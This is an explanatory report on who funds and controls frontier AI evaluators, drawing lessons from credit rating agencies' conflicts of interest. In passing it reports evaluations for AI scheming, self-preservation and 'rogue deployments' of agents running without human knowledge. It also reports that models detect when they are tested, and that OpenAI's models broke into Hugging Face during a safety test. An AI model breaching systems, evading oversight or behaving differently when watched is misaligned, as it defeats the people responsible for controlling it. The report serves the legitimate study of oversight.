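# Nonprofit, commercial and government evaluators of frontier AI: who pays, who controls, and what it does to the findings

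## Who evaluates frontier AI, and how an evaluation is carried out

Frontier AI evaluation means testing the most capable general-purpose AI models for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour. A test might check whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it will deceive the people supervising it. The companies that build these models, usually called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They test their own models, and since 2023 outside organisations have tested many of them as well. These outside organisations are called evaluators, and they include charities, companies and government bodies.

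Governments and business customers use evaluators' findings to judge risks they have little means of checking themselves. But an evaluator needs money to pay its staff, and usually needs the developer's permission to see a model before release. Whoever provides either has some power over the evaluator. How much power, and whether it changes what the evaluator reports, depends a good deal on what kind of organisation the evaluator is and the terms of each evaluation.

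### Why developers' own tests are not enough

A developer is better placed than anyone else to test its own model, because it has the training records and the engineers who built it. But it also has a product to launch, usually in a hurry, and a good safety result helps sell that product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe the pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. They also worry that close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts.

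Anthropic shows confidential material to evaluators, who then report their evidence and conclusions to the public. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic does not publish everything because some of the relevant facts would help criminals or rival companies.

Outside evaluators can also specialise. Apollo Research, which looks for scheming (when a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend), argues that detecting it is neither central to building a product nor a way to stand out from competitors. An outside group can concentrate the expertise and apply it to several developers' models, provided that several developers agree to take part.

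There is some evidence that outside testing works. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American government institutes found safety problems through testing, and developers fixed them before release. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all do this kind of work, so it is not a neutral source on the value of outside scrutiny, though the fixes it reports are concrete results.

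Outsiders cannot redo every test, though. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, its staff retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to estimate the worst a malicious user might achieve. Few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment for that. So, as OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains, the company asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating the experiment. Their comments changed the final procedure, but OpenAI took the measurements itself.

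### Evaluation and audit

An evaluation measures what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. An audit checks a company's claims or practices against stated criteria and ends in a formal opinion, for which the auditor needs records and interviews with staff. A group can measure a model's hacking skill without judging whether the company kept its promises.

People have confused informal evaluations with audits from the start. The earliest report listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates from March 2023 and covers OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some readers mistook this work by METR, a nonprofit research group, for an audit, and METR issued a statement saying it was not one. Its staff had run informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. Nobody formally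 expected the results to affect a release, and the staff lacked the access that a proper evaluation would need. METR's position has changed considerably since then, but the statement is still a useful list of what an audit requires.

According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an overview from the research group MINT, the Illinois statute SB 315 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 1, 2028, and to publish summaries.

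Such an opinion will be worth less the more the auditor has to take the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much an audit depends on that trust. At the lowest level, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one particular system. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

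### Charities, companies and government bodies

A charity has no owners. Its board controls it and must spend its income, which comes mostly from donations and grants, on a stated purpose. The board answers to regulators and, in practice, also to whoever decides whether to renew its grants. METR, a charity, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does, however, receive large amounts of free model use from developers, funding from the British government's AI Security Institute, and payment from the European AI Office for technical assistance.

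A commercial evaluator is owned by its shareholders and funded by sales and investment. Its obvious customers are the developers whose models it judges. If the developer both chooses and pays the evaluator, the arrangement follows the client-pays model, as in financial auditing. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes one company that sells evaluations, Irregular, which started in Tel Aviv in 2023, employs about 45 people and has raised roughly $80 million from venture capital firms. Some companies register as public benefit corporations, whose charters commit them to a stated public purpose alongside profit. This safeguard is limited because in Delaware, where many American companies register, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the commitment.

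A government body spends public money and answers to a minister or other official, and through that person to a legislature. Some government bodies have legal powers that no private evaluator has, but most of those that evaluate frontier AI do not. The American one is part of the Commerce Department and has operated as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) referred to the department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently the same body under a new name.

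The table shows the situation in late 2026. Among the organisations it lists, Transluce builds tools for examining how AI models behave, and Goodfire studies the models' internal workings.

| Organisation | Legal form | Main income | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Charity (US) | Donations; free model use from developers | None |
| Transluce | Charity (US) | Donations and grants | None |
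| Apollo Research | Company, formerly a charity | Customers and investors | None |
| Irregular | Company | Venture capital and customers | None |
| Goodfire | Public benefit corporation | Venture capital and customers | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department | Taxes | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |
| CAISI (CAISSI in recent reporting) | Part of the US Commerce Department | Taxes | None to compel testing; developers cooperate voluntarily |
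| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | EU budget | Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information, evaluate models and fine providers |

Private companies seldom publish how much of their income comes from customers and how much from investors, so the entries for the three companies list the sources without ranking them.

Seven of the eight organisations can see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees (right-hand column). Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). That applies about as much to a government institute without legal powers as to a charity.

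### One engagement, from selection to decision

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their own companies, to find out whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the terms of the exercise with unusual candor, so this section uses it as the main example and notes where other engagements differ.

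An evaluation starts with the choice of evaluator, which the developer normally makes. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of which came out of partnerships with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download, so METR did not need anyone's consent. Personal ties and politics can both affect who gets the work. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading AI companies.

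The contract covers both payment and confidentiality. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or through free or subsidised use of its models, and states that payment never depends on the result. METR declines the cash but uses the free access. OpenAI has also published excerpts from its agreements. Under these, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement, and the evaluator must get written approval before publishing. The evaluator agrees to these terms before testing begins, so it gives up some control over its findings without knowing what they will be.

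The developer then decides how much access to give the evaluator. In METR's exercise, each company provided its most capable internal model, including the raw text of the model's reasoning, and private information on how staff monitored their AI agents. Few evaluators get this much access. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes had days where they used to have weeks, and that they often shared a single connection with strict limits on use. Secrecy also restricts discussion inside the evaluator. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, in which only the researchers directly involved know the details of an unreleased model, and they use codenames when they talk about it. Presumably, fewer colleagues can check the work as a result.

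In a typical test at Irregular, staff instruct a model to carry out a cyberattack and tell it that it is in a safe environment, often a sandbox (an isolated computer system) with no internet connection. The UK AI Security Institute received an early version of an Anthropic model on September 22, 2025 and looked for warning signs such as attempts at self-preservation. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the testers checked their results by removing key features of the test environment, which helps to show what caused the model's behaviour.

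Cost limits this stage even when the developer neither pays the evaluator nor makes any demands. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test built on unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a model that behaves well in a test may not behave well elsewhere.

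METR next drafted a private report for each of the four companies, and each company decided which of its non-public facts could go into the public version. A company could withdraw without any announcement until it had approved any such facts. METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement when it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. The contract excerpts show that OpenAI's standard terms are stricter. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

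A published evaluation can still contradict the developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day, after Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and did so, which lets readers know how much was withheld, though they cannot assess that evidence themselves.

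A government evaluator may face pressure over a draft from higher in government as well as from the developer. According to PBS News, officials at the Commerce Department's centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

The last step is deciding what to do with the findings, which in most cases is up to the developer alone. A charity or commercial evaluator can publish a warning if its contract allows, but it cannot stop a model's release. METR's exercise did not coincide with a release, because METR designed it as a periodic check on whole companies. Of the eight organisations in the table, only the EU AI Office can back its conclusions with legal force.

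### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, during a safety test. Until then, much outside testing had looked at the finished model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It proposes embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with the access of an employee. By mid-September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they would welcome evaluators on such terms, and The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported on a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for the arrangement. In October Anthropic,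 which had also signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators, began giving METR employee-like access. Some of the new demand for evaluators predates the break-in, since the governor of Illinois had signed SB 315 on July 6, but the break-in made it urgent to find enough evaluators and decide who should pay them. Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to provide embedded evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to pay for them itself while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

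## What happens when the judged company pays: the record of credit ratings

When Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture for embedded evaluators, it entered the same kind of arrangement that has funded credit rating agencies since the 1970s. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to default, or miss payments on its debt. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. Companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds, which are tradable loans, are called issuers. The agency publishes a grade between AAA (safest) and D (in default). The issuer pays for the grade, and investors read it for free.

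Investors want accurate credit ratings, while issuers want high ones because they can then borrow at lower interest. Issuers pay the rating agencies, but the ratings are worth buying only as long as investors believe them. Economists have studied this conflict for decades. They can compare ratings with later defaults, and they know when the agencies changed who paid. Nobody studying AI evaluators has either advantage.

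### When a false rating pays

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) modeled when a rating agency will publish a good rating despite finding a problem. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *p*. The agency examines the investment and gets a private signal of its quality, which is right with probability *e*, between one half and one. It then offers the issuer a rating, and the issuer pays a fee *f* only if it wants the rating published. If investors catch the agency lying, it loses its future profits, *L*.

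Suppose the signal is bad. If the agency proposes an honest "bad" rating, the issuer declines to buy it, so the agency earns nothing now and keeps *L*. If the agency proposes "good" instead, it collects *f* but risks exposure. Investors discover the lie only if the investment defaults. For that, the investment must really be bad (probability *e*, given the bad signal) and must then fail (probability *p*). The lie therefore earns *f* + (1 − *e* × *p*) × *L* on average, against *L* for honesty. The agency inflates the rating when

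*f* > *e* × *p* × *L*

that is, when the fee exceeds the expected loss of reputation.

Suppose a rating agency's signal is right 80% of the time, bad investments default 25% of the time, and the agency would lose $150 in future profits if a lie were discovered, with all amounts per investor. Even with this fairly good signal, only one lie in five is discovered, so the expected loss from lying is 0.8 × 0.25 × $150 = $30. The agency would therefore gain by lying for a fee of $40, but not for a fee of $20.

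The fee the agency can charge depends on how many investors take ratings at face value. The other investors understand the agency's incentives and ignore a rating it would have given regardless of quality. With a false "good" rating, the issuer sells two units to each trusting investor and none to the rest, whereas with no rating it sells one unit to every investor. The issuer will pay at most the difference in revenue for the false rating.

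Suppose each unit repays $100, or nothing in a default. A trusting investor who sees a "good" rating values a unit at $95, while an investor with no rating values it at $87.50. If half the investors are trusting, a false "good" rating raises the issuer's revenue per investor from $87.50 to $95, so the issuer will pay at most $7.50 for it, and the agency stays honest. If 80% are trusting, revenue per investor rises to $152, so the issuer will pay up to $64.50, and the agency inflates the rating. The agency switches from honest to inflated ratings when about 62% of investors are trusting.

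The agency has more reason to inflate ratings in a boom, because more investors trust the ratings and fewer investments fail. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in a revision of *The Credit Ratings Game*, added that an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for an issuer that brings large or repeated business. They also tried a two-round version, in which the reputation at stake is the profit from the second round. In that version, the agency lies in the first round unless later profits count for at least 1/(*e* × *p*) times as much as present ones. With the numbers above, that is five times as much. Reputation is a weaker restraint than agency executives tend to suggest, unless failures come often or the future business is very large.

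In this model, an agency profits by lying because an honest bad rating earns it nothing. A fee paid in advance, whatever the finding, removes that incentive. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three agencies to agree to charge this way for some products. OpenAI's promise that its payments to assessors never depend on the result follows the same logic. But an issuer can still keep a bad rating quiet, and an agency that has already been paid has less reason to do careful work. Bolton and colleagues would therefore also require disclosure of every rating and outside oversight of methods. Even with a flat fee, an evaluator that hopes to be hired again could lose future work by being harsh.

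### Biased results from honest tests

An issuer can also get a flattering grade without anyone lying, by asking several agencies what grade they would give and publishing the one it likes. Skreta and Veldkamp modeled this practice in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) and showed that the published grades are too high even when every agency's forecast is unbiased.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a developer's new model can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and the company's policy calls for extra safeguards at 45%. Evaluators measure the figure honestly but imprecisely. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The developer commissions one, two or three evaluations and publishes only the lowest score.

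| Evaluations commissioned | Average published result | Chance that the published result is below 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 31% |
| 2 | 44.4% | 52% |
| 3 | 41.5% | 67% |

On average, the milder of two such results is 0.56 standard deviations below the true value, and the mildest of three is 0.85 below. A developer that gets three evaluations and publishes only the mildest has a two-in-three chance of avoiding safeguards its model needs. Checking the evaluators' honesty would not reveal the problem, because each did its job properly. If the developer published all three results, their average would have a standard deviation of only 5.8 points and would inform readers better than any single test.

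The bias grows in proportion to the noise. If the standard deviation were 2 points, choosing the best of three results would gain the developer only 1.7 points, hardly worth the cost of the extra tests. If it were 20 points, the gain would be 17. Skreta and Veldkamp explain the timing of the trouble in credit ratings the same way. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, and for a long time upgrades were more common than downgrades. In their account, issuers had little incentive to shop for ratings until assets became so complex that the agencies' forecasts differed widely.

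Readers can correct for selection if they know how many evaluations there were. Anyone who knew about the two unpublished results in the example could add 8.5 points to the published figure and be right on average. Readers usually don't know the number. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, admitted in 2008 that there was a lot of shopping for ratings, and that the market could not tell which agencies had looked at a deal without being hired to rate it.

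Shopping for ratings is much harder when the agency does not need the issuer's cooperation. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, explain that Moody's and S&P rate essentially all publicly issued, taxable American corporate bonds, whether or not the issuer pays. They can do so because companies with public bonds publish detailed accounts. The agencies had no such public data for complex bundles of loans, so an issuer could avoid an unwelcome rating by withholding information. Similarly, an evaluator can test a downloadable AI model, such as DeepSeek's, without the developer's permission, but needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic. A contract that requires the developer's approval before publication makes it even easier for the developer to select which findings appear.

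### The switch of the 1970s

Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. They stopped in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying spread. Subscribers could now copy the ratings for others who had not paid, and the agencies could do little to prevent it.

Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, while its closest rival, S&P, continued to charge investors until July 1974. During those four years, the two agencies often rated the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. It used Moody's rating of the same bond as the benchmark, so a general improvement in borrowers' finances could not explain a change in the gap between the two agencies' ratings.

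Before the switch, S&P's grades were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, and it cut the interest rate that issuers paid by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers estimated that this saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. According to the journal version (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012), grades rose only where S&P could expect higher fees, or where the bond's credit quality was lower and the issuer therefore had more to gain.

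This is a very clean test of the client-pays model, but it only compares S&P's grades with Moody's, so it can't show whether S&P's earlier grades were too harsh. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied both agencies' switches to charging issuers and reached a much more favorable conclusion. After an agency switched, it predicted defaults better and sooner than its investor-paid rival. Where issuer-paid agencies gave the more optimistic grade, the company tended to earn higher profits later. Bonsall argues that a contract with the issuer improves the flow of private information. Becker and Milbourn likewise report that agencies consider a firm's non-public information only if the firm pays.

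The two findings can both be true, because a client can give its evaluator better information and also have influence over it. The better information may even explain part of the pattern that Jiang and colleagues attributed to conflicts of interest, since private facts presumably matter most for risky borrowers. Bonsall's evidence is a reason not to assume that an evaluator that takes no money from the client will do better work if it also has less information.

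For AI, the lesson is about access at least as much as money. METR gets unusually deep access without taking developers' money, so a developer can choose to open its records to an evaluator it does not pay. The advantage Bonsall found therefore does not depend on a fee.

### More competition among raters

Politicians and investors' representatives have often hoped that new agencies would force the old ones to raise their standards. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the rise of Fitch, which for most of its history had been much smaller than Moody's and S&P. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and truck transport. This let them test whether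 Moody's and S&P behaved differently in industries where Fitch had become a serious rival.

The older agencies' ratings were worse where Fitch had a larger market share. Where its share was higher by one standard deviation, about 14 percentage points, their company ratings were higher by 0.19 of a step, roughly equivalent to one company in five moving up from A− to A. The ratings also explained less of the interest rates that investors demanded and predicted default less well. In industries where Fitch was weak, companies that S&P rated as speculative (below BBB−) were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safer, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch was strong. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition had reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting, which would mean a smaller *L* in the inflation model.

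The 7.7 and 2.2 come from one version of the analysis and deserve some caution. The effect on grades is not very robust either. It fell to about one company in nine, and was only weakly significant, when Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time and adjusted for its finances. Fitch might also have grown fastest in industries that differed in ways missing from the data. Becker and Milbourn worked hard to exclude this, for instance by replacing Fitch's actual later growth with growth predicted from its 1995 share. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, adjusted differently for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

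Results from other markets are mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P's and Moody's grades for government debt rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, a smaller and relatively lenient agency, gained share. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite research showing that ratings of insurance companies became more informative once S&P began competing with the single established agency, and evidence that competition improves stock analysts' work. But the investment firms that use stock analysts' advice pay for it, at least indirectly, and everyone can see within months whether a forecast was right, whereas a bond may have ten or 20 years to run after its first rating.

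Competition between rating agencies seems to help when users pay and mistakes show up quickly. When the judged company pays and mistakes take years to appear, a new rival gives that company another agency to hire. Some evidence suggests that this lowers standards, but it is disputed.

### The mortgage securities of 2007–08

The agencies' worst failure came in structured finance. Investment banks bought thousands of home loans, pooled them and sold investors the right to the repayments. They cut each pool into slices, or tranches, and the holders of the senior slice were paid first. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) were built the same way from securities and other debts. A bank could adjust the slices until the senior one qualified for a AAA grade, and the agencies sold advice on what grade a given design would get.

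This market had all the conditions in the two models. Lenders made about $65 billion of subprime loans (mortgages to borrowers with weak credit) in 1995 and about $600 billion in 2006. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. Bolton and colleagues cite figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showing that just 12 banks and other arrangers brought 80% of the subprime mortgage deals in the SEC's sample, and 11 brought 92% of the CDO deals. An agency typically got its fee only if the bank used its rating, and losing one bank meant losing a long series of future deals.

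The SEC found that analysts discussed fees and market share when discussing rating decisions and methods. One senior manager wrote that the CDO team had disagreed with a colleague because "it would negatively impact business". The agencies had no duty to check the loans behind the securities they rated. When one agency reviewed 45 loan files, it found signs of fraud or misrepresentation in almost all of them. From 2007 the agencies downgraded these securities in large numbers.

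S&P's own records show a subtler kind of pressure. In July 2005, it was introducing a new rating model called E3, and bankers complained that rival agencies could already offer them better terms. A senior manager then reported that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the introduction, and mentioned one bank's comment that E3 would cost S&P business. This account comes from the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which S&P agreed to when it settled with the government. Nobody had to falsify a grade, because delaying the stricter method let every analyst keep applying the old one in good faith.

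In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P*. PBS reported that S&P did not have to admit wrongdoing. Moody's settled for $864 million in January 2017. DW's *Moody's agrees to pay $864 mln for ratings deception* (2017) reported that Connecticut's attorney general, George Jepsen, said the demands of powerful banking clients had directly influenced Moody's ratings.

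Stuart Delery, then acting associate attorney general, stressed that S&P would pay substantially more than it had earned from rating the securities in the lawsuit. But the penalty was a weaker deterrent than that comparison suggests, because the inflation condition depends on the loss an agency expects when it assigns the rating. If S&P's managers in 2005 had put the chance of such a penalty at one in 20, the expected cost would have been about $69 million, and the penalty itself would have come a decade later, probably under their successors.

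How much of the disaster to blame on issuers' fees is still an open question. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the agency, relying on its historical data and assumptions, had greatly underestimated how bad things could get, and plenty of people who took no fees from issuers made the same mistake. But research that Bolton and colleagues cite shows that agencies graded large issuers' products more favourably, which is hard to explain by a shared misjudgement of house prices. The settlements and the internal messages also make it difficult to believe that fees had no effect.

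### Why charging investors is not a simple cure

Going back to charging investors, an obvious remedy if issuer payment biases ratings, would leave agencies unable to afford much research. Once one subscriber passes on a rating, others can use it for free, so few will pay. Photocopiers had already created this problem by 1974, and it is worse now. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, concludes that charging investors leads to too little information. In the same theory, issuer payment can be efficient, provided that someone can force issuers to disclose the ratings they buy.

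Investors also have a stake in ratings, since a fund that holds a bond would rather not see it downgraded. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which the client's position biased investor-paid ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, whose scrutiny seems to have restrained the raters. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, but it fits the general pattern that raters favour whoever they depend on for revenue.

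A rating agency's owners can influence its ratings, as its clients can. After Moody's became publicly traded in 2000, two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of it. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to bonds from companies in which those two shareholders had important investments. The gap was wider when the investment was larger or had been held longer. This could have happened without the shareholders asking for better ratings. So a rule about who pays the fee would not be enough to prevent bias at a commercial evaluator whose investors also own shares in AI developers.

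### How far the comparison carries over to AI

AI evaluation shares several features with the mortgage-securities market, some in stronger form. There are few clients, so a commercial evaluator that lost one of the leading developers would lose a good part of its possible market. No rating agency faced that risk with an ordinary corporate borrower. The business also repeats, since a developer that releases a new model every few months can reconsider its choice of evaluator each time. In the inflation model, this gives the evaluator much more to lose than the fee for one job.

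Frontier models are complex, so evaluation results are noisy. Two competent teams can get quite different scores from the same model if one has more time or better tools for drawing out its abilities, and results are even less certain if the model recognises that it is being tested. Developers can benefit from this noise by selecting among the results. A developer that commissions only one outside team per question can still choose which questions to ask and which answers to quote when it announces the model, though it cannot pick the mildest of several answers to the same question.

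Law has played a much larger part in credit ratings than in AI evaluation so far. From 1975 the SEC designated certain agencies whose ratings counted for regulatory purposes. Rules barred many pension and money market funds from holding bonds below a certain grade, and let banks and insurers set aside less capital against highly rated ones. Investors had to care about a bond's grade even if they doubted it. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than who paid for them did. If so, the history of ratings makes client payment look more dangerous than it is in a market where readers can ignore an evaluator they distrust.

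AI evaluation may change once the Illinois audit requirement takes effect. Some of the demand will then come from companies that need an opinion to satisfy the law, and they will have little reason to pay extra for a thorough one. Some proposals address the same concern by having someone other than the client assign the evaluator.

The lack of regular, visible failures in AI is the difference that makes measurement hardest. Bonds default in public, so after some years anyone can count how many of an agency's bonds went bad after it rated them safe. No such count exists for AI, because most dangerous abilities that an evaluator might miss will not cause a public disaster. When something does go wrong, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the evaluator had seen the warning signs. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always recognise a lie after a default, which they call "somewhat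 extreme" even for bonds. The break-in at Hugging Face was very public, but it did not settle whether any evaluator's published finding had been right, because it happened at a stage that most outside testing did not cover.

The inflation condition shows how much the visibility of failures matters. If only 1% of bad products fail visibly, instead of the 25% in the earlier example, the expected loss of reputation drops from $30 to $1.20, with the signal still at 80% and future profits still at $150. Almost any fee exceeds that loss. In the two-round version, future profits would have to count for 125 times as much as present ones to deter inflation, up from five times. These figures are only illustrative, and the model ignores evaluators' motives besides profit. But an evaluator that cites its reputation as a guarantee of honesty is relying on a mechanism that works only when people can see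 failures.

AI evaluators also have no common scale like AAA to D. An evaluator under pressure can soften a sentence, drop a test or narrow the question, none of which shows up as a higher grade. Jiang and colleagues could detect S&P's shift only because Moody's had graded the same bonds on a comparable scale without changing how it charged. The nearest equivalent would be for a government institute or a charity to run the same tests on the same models as developer-paid evaluators and publish every result. A persistent gap between the two sets of scores would be the first usable measure of how payment by developers affects the findings.

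## Companies that sell AI evaluations

A company that evaluates AI models usually has several lines of business, whereas Moody's and S&P earned most of their money from ratings. Some customers of AI evaluation companies want a reassuring report to publish, while others want a tool that catches misbehaving models, because they will bear the damage if it misses one.

### What the companies sell, and to whom

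Evaluation companies earn money most directly by charging a developer to test its model. The developer's engineers want to hear about faults while there is still time to fix them, while its managers want a published result that won't delay the launch or embarrass the company. The conflict of interest is therefore weaker when results stay private than when they are published, even if the same people do both kinds of testing for the same fee.

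Developers also buy training material from evaluation companies, which know how to set difficult tasks and score the results automatically. A developer can use the same kind of tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, to train a model by rewarding success. The customer wants a more capable model, so the evaluator earns money by increasing the abilities that its safety tests are meant to detect.

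Monitoring and security software has a wider market, since any business that lets AI agents write code or handle customer data may want to watch them. These buyers want accurate warnings, but also few false alarms and a low price. Companies that pay for certification need to reassure their customers and would like to pass cheaply. The AI Underwriting Company combines standards with insurance, which could encourage stricter checks because the insurer pays when a system fails.

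Government agencies also buy tests. By May 2024 Apollo Research had a contract with the British government's institute to develop evaluations for deception. An agency that buys a test usually gains nothing if a particular model passes it. Large contractors have more mixed incentives, because a contractor that makes money installing a model has a reason to find it fit for use. Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm that gets nearly all its revenue from the federal government, offers security testing of AI systems and also builds systems on developers' models. In 2025 it put a version of Meta's Llama on the International Space Station.

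Investors also fund evaluation companies, and they want those companies to grow. Irregular, whose GPT-5 assessment OpenAI reviewed before publication, has raised $80 million. If each of its roughly 45 employees cost $400,000 a year, including computing, that money would last more than four years without any sales, so Irregular could afford to lose a customer. But its investors hope for large sales, and the leading developers are among the few customers who could provide them.

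### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research started as a project under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles money and legal matters for groups without a charity of their own. On January 20, 2026, it announced that it was leaving the sponsor and becoming a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) said the main reason was growing demand from developers and others for its research and evaluations, which it expected to struggle to meet at scale as a nonprofit. It also argued that safety research and tools were far behind what the risks required, and that catching up would take a much larger organisation. Finally, it expected frontier AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

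The new company set up a separate team to turn research into products, starting with software to monitor and control AI agents that write code. It would continue its research and its evaluation work for developers, and donors would still pay for part of the research and for the governance work. Apollo raised a first round of investment, led by the venture firm 50Y, to build the products. It said investors had offered more than it wanted to take.

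When a charity becomes a company, the new shareholders can gain at the donors' expense if the company gets the charity's assets for less than they are worth. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property and paid the nonprofit that amount. It had not yet decided what would happen to the nonprofit, but said the remaining money would go to the original mission, such as building up the field of evaluations. Apollo also said it had always told foundations that it might convert, and had discussed the possibility publicly since 2023.

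Apollo's main safeguard for the future is a set of board seats reserved for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and have a special mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. They hold the third seat, and will hold the sixth once the board grows to that size. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who left over safety concerns and now leads the AI Futures Project.

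A mission director can see the accounts, question the managers, vote against a deal and resign in public, and the mandate makes it harder for shareholders to complain that the director neglected their profits. But mission directors hold one of three board seats now and would hold two of six later, so the other directors can outvote them unless the mission directors have a veto. Apollo's announcement left out who appoints these directors and who can remove them, which matters at least as much as their mandate.

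Public benefit corporation status protects a company's mission less than the name suggests. In Delaware, directors of these corporations must balance shareholders' financial interests against the stated purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty protects directors who turn down a lucrative contract for the sake of the mission, but it does not require them to turn it down. In a private company, shareholders need at least 2% of the shares to sue over a breach of the duty, and customers, donors and the public cannot sue. Since 2020, shareholders have been able to drop the public purpose by a simple majority vote instead of the two-thirds previously required.

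These safeguards work best on big, visible decisions, such as whether to sell training environments or accept a takeover offer. They do little to protect individual findings, because the board will never review an evaluator's decision to soften a sentence to keep a client happy.

### The case for safety as a business

Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, published a personal essay, *The case for AGI safety products*, alongside the announcement. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems that could competently run research projects that would take a human expert six months or more. He argues that some tools both make such systems safer and earn a profit, and that people who care about the risks should build them before others do it purely for money.

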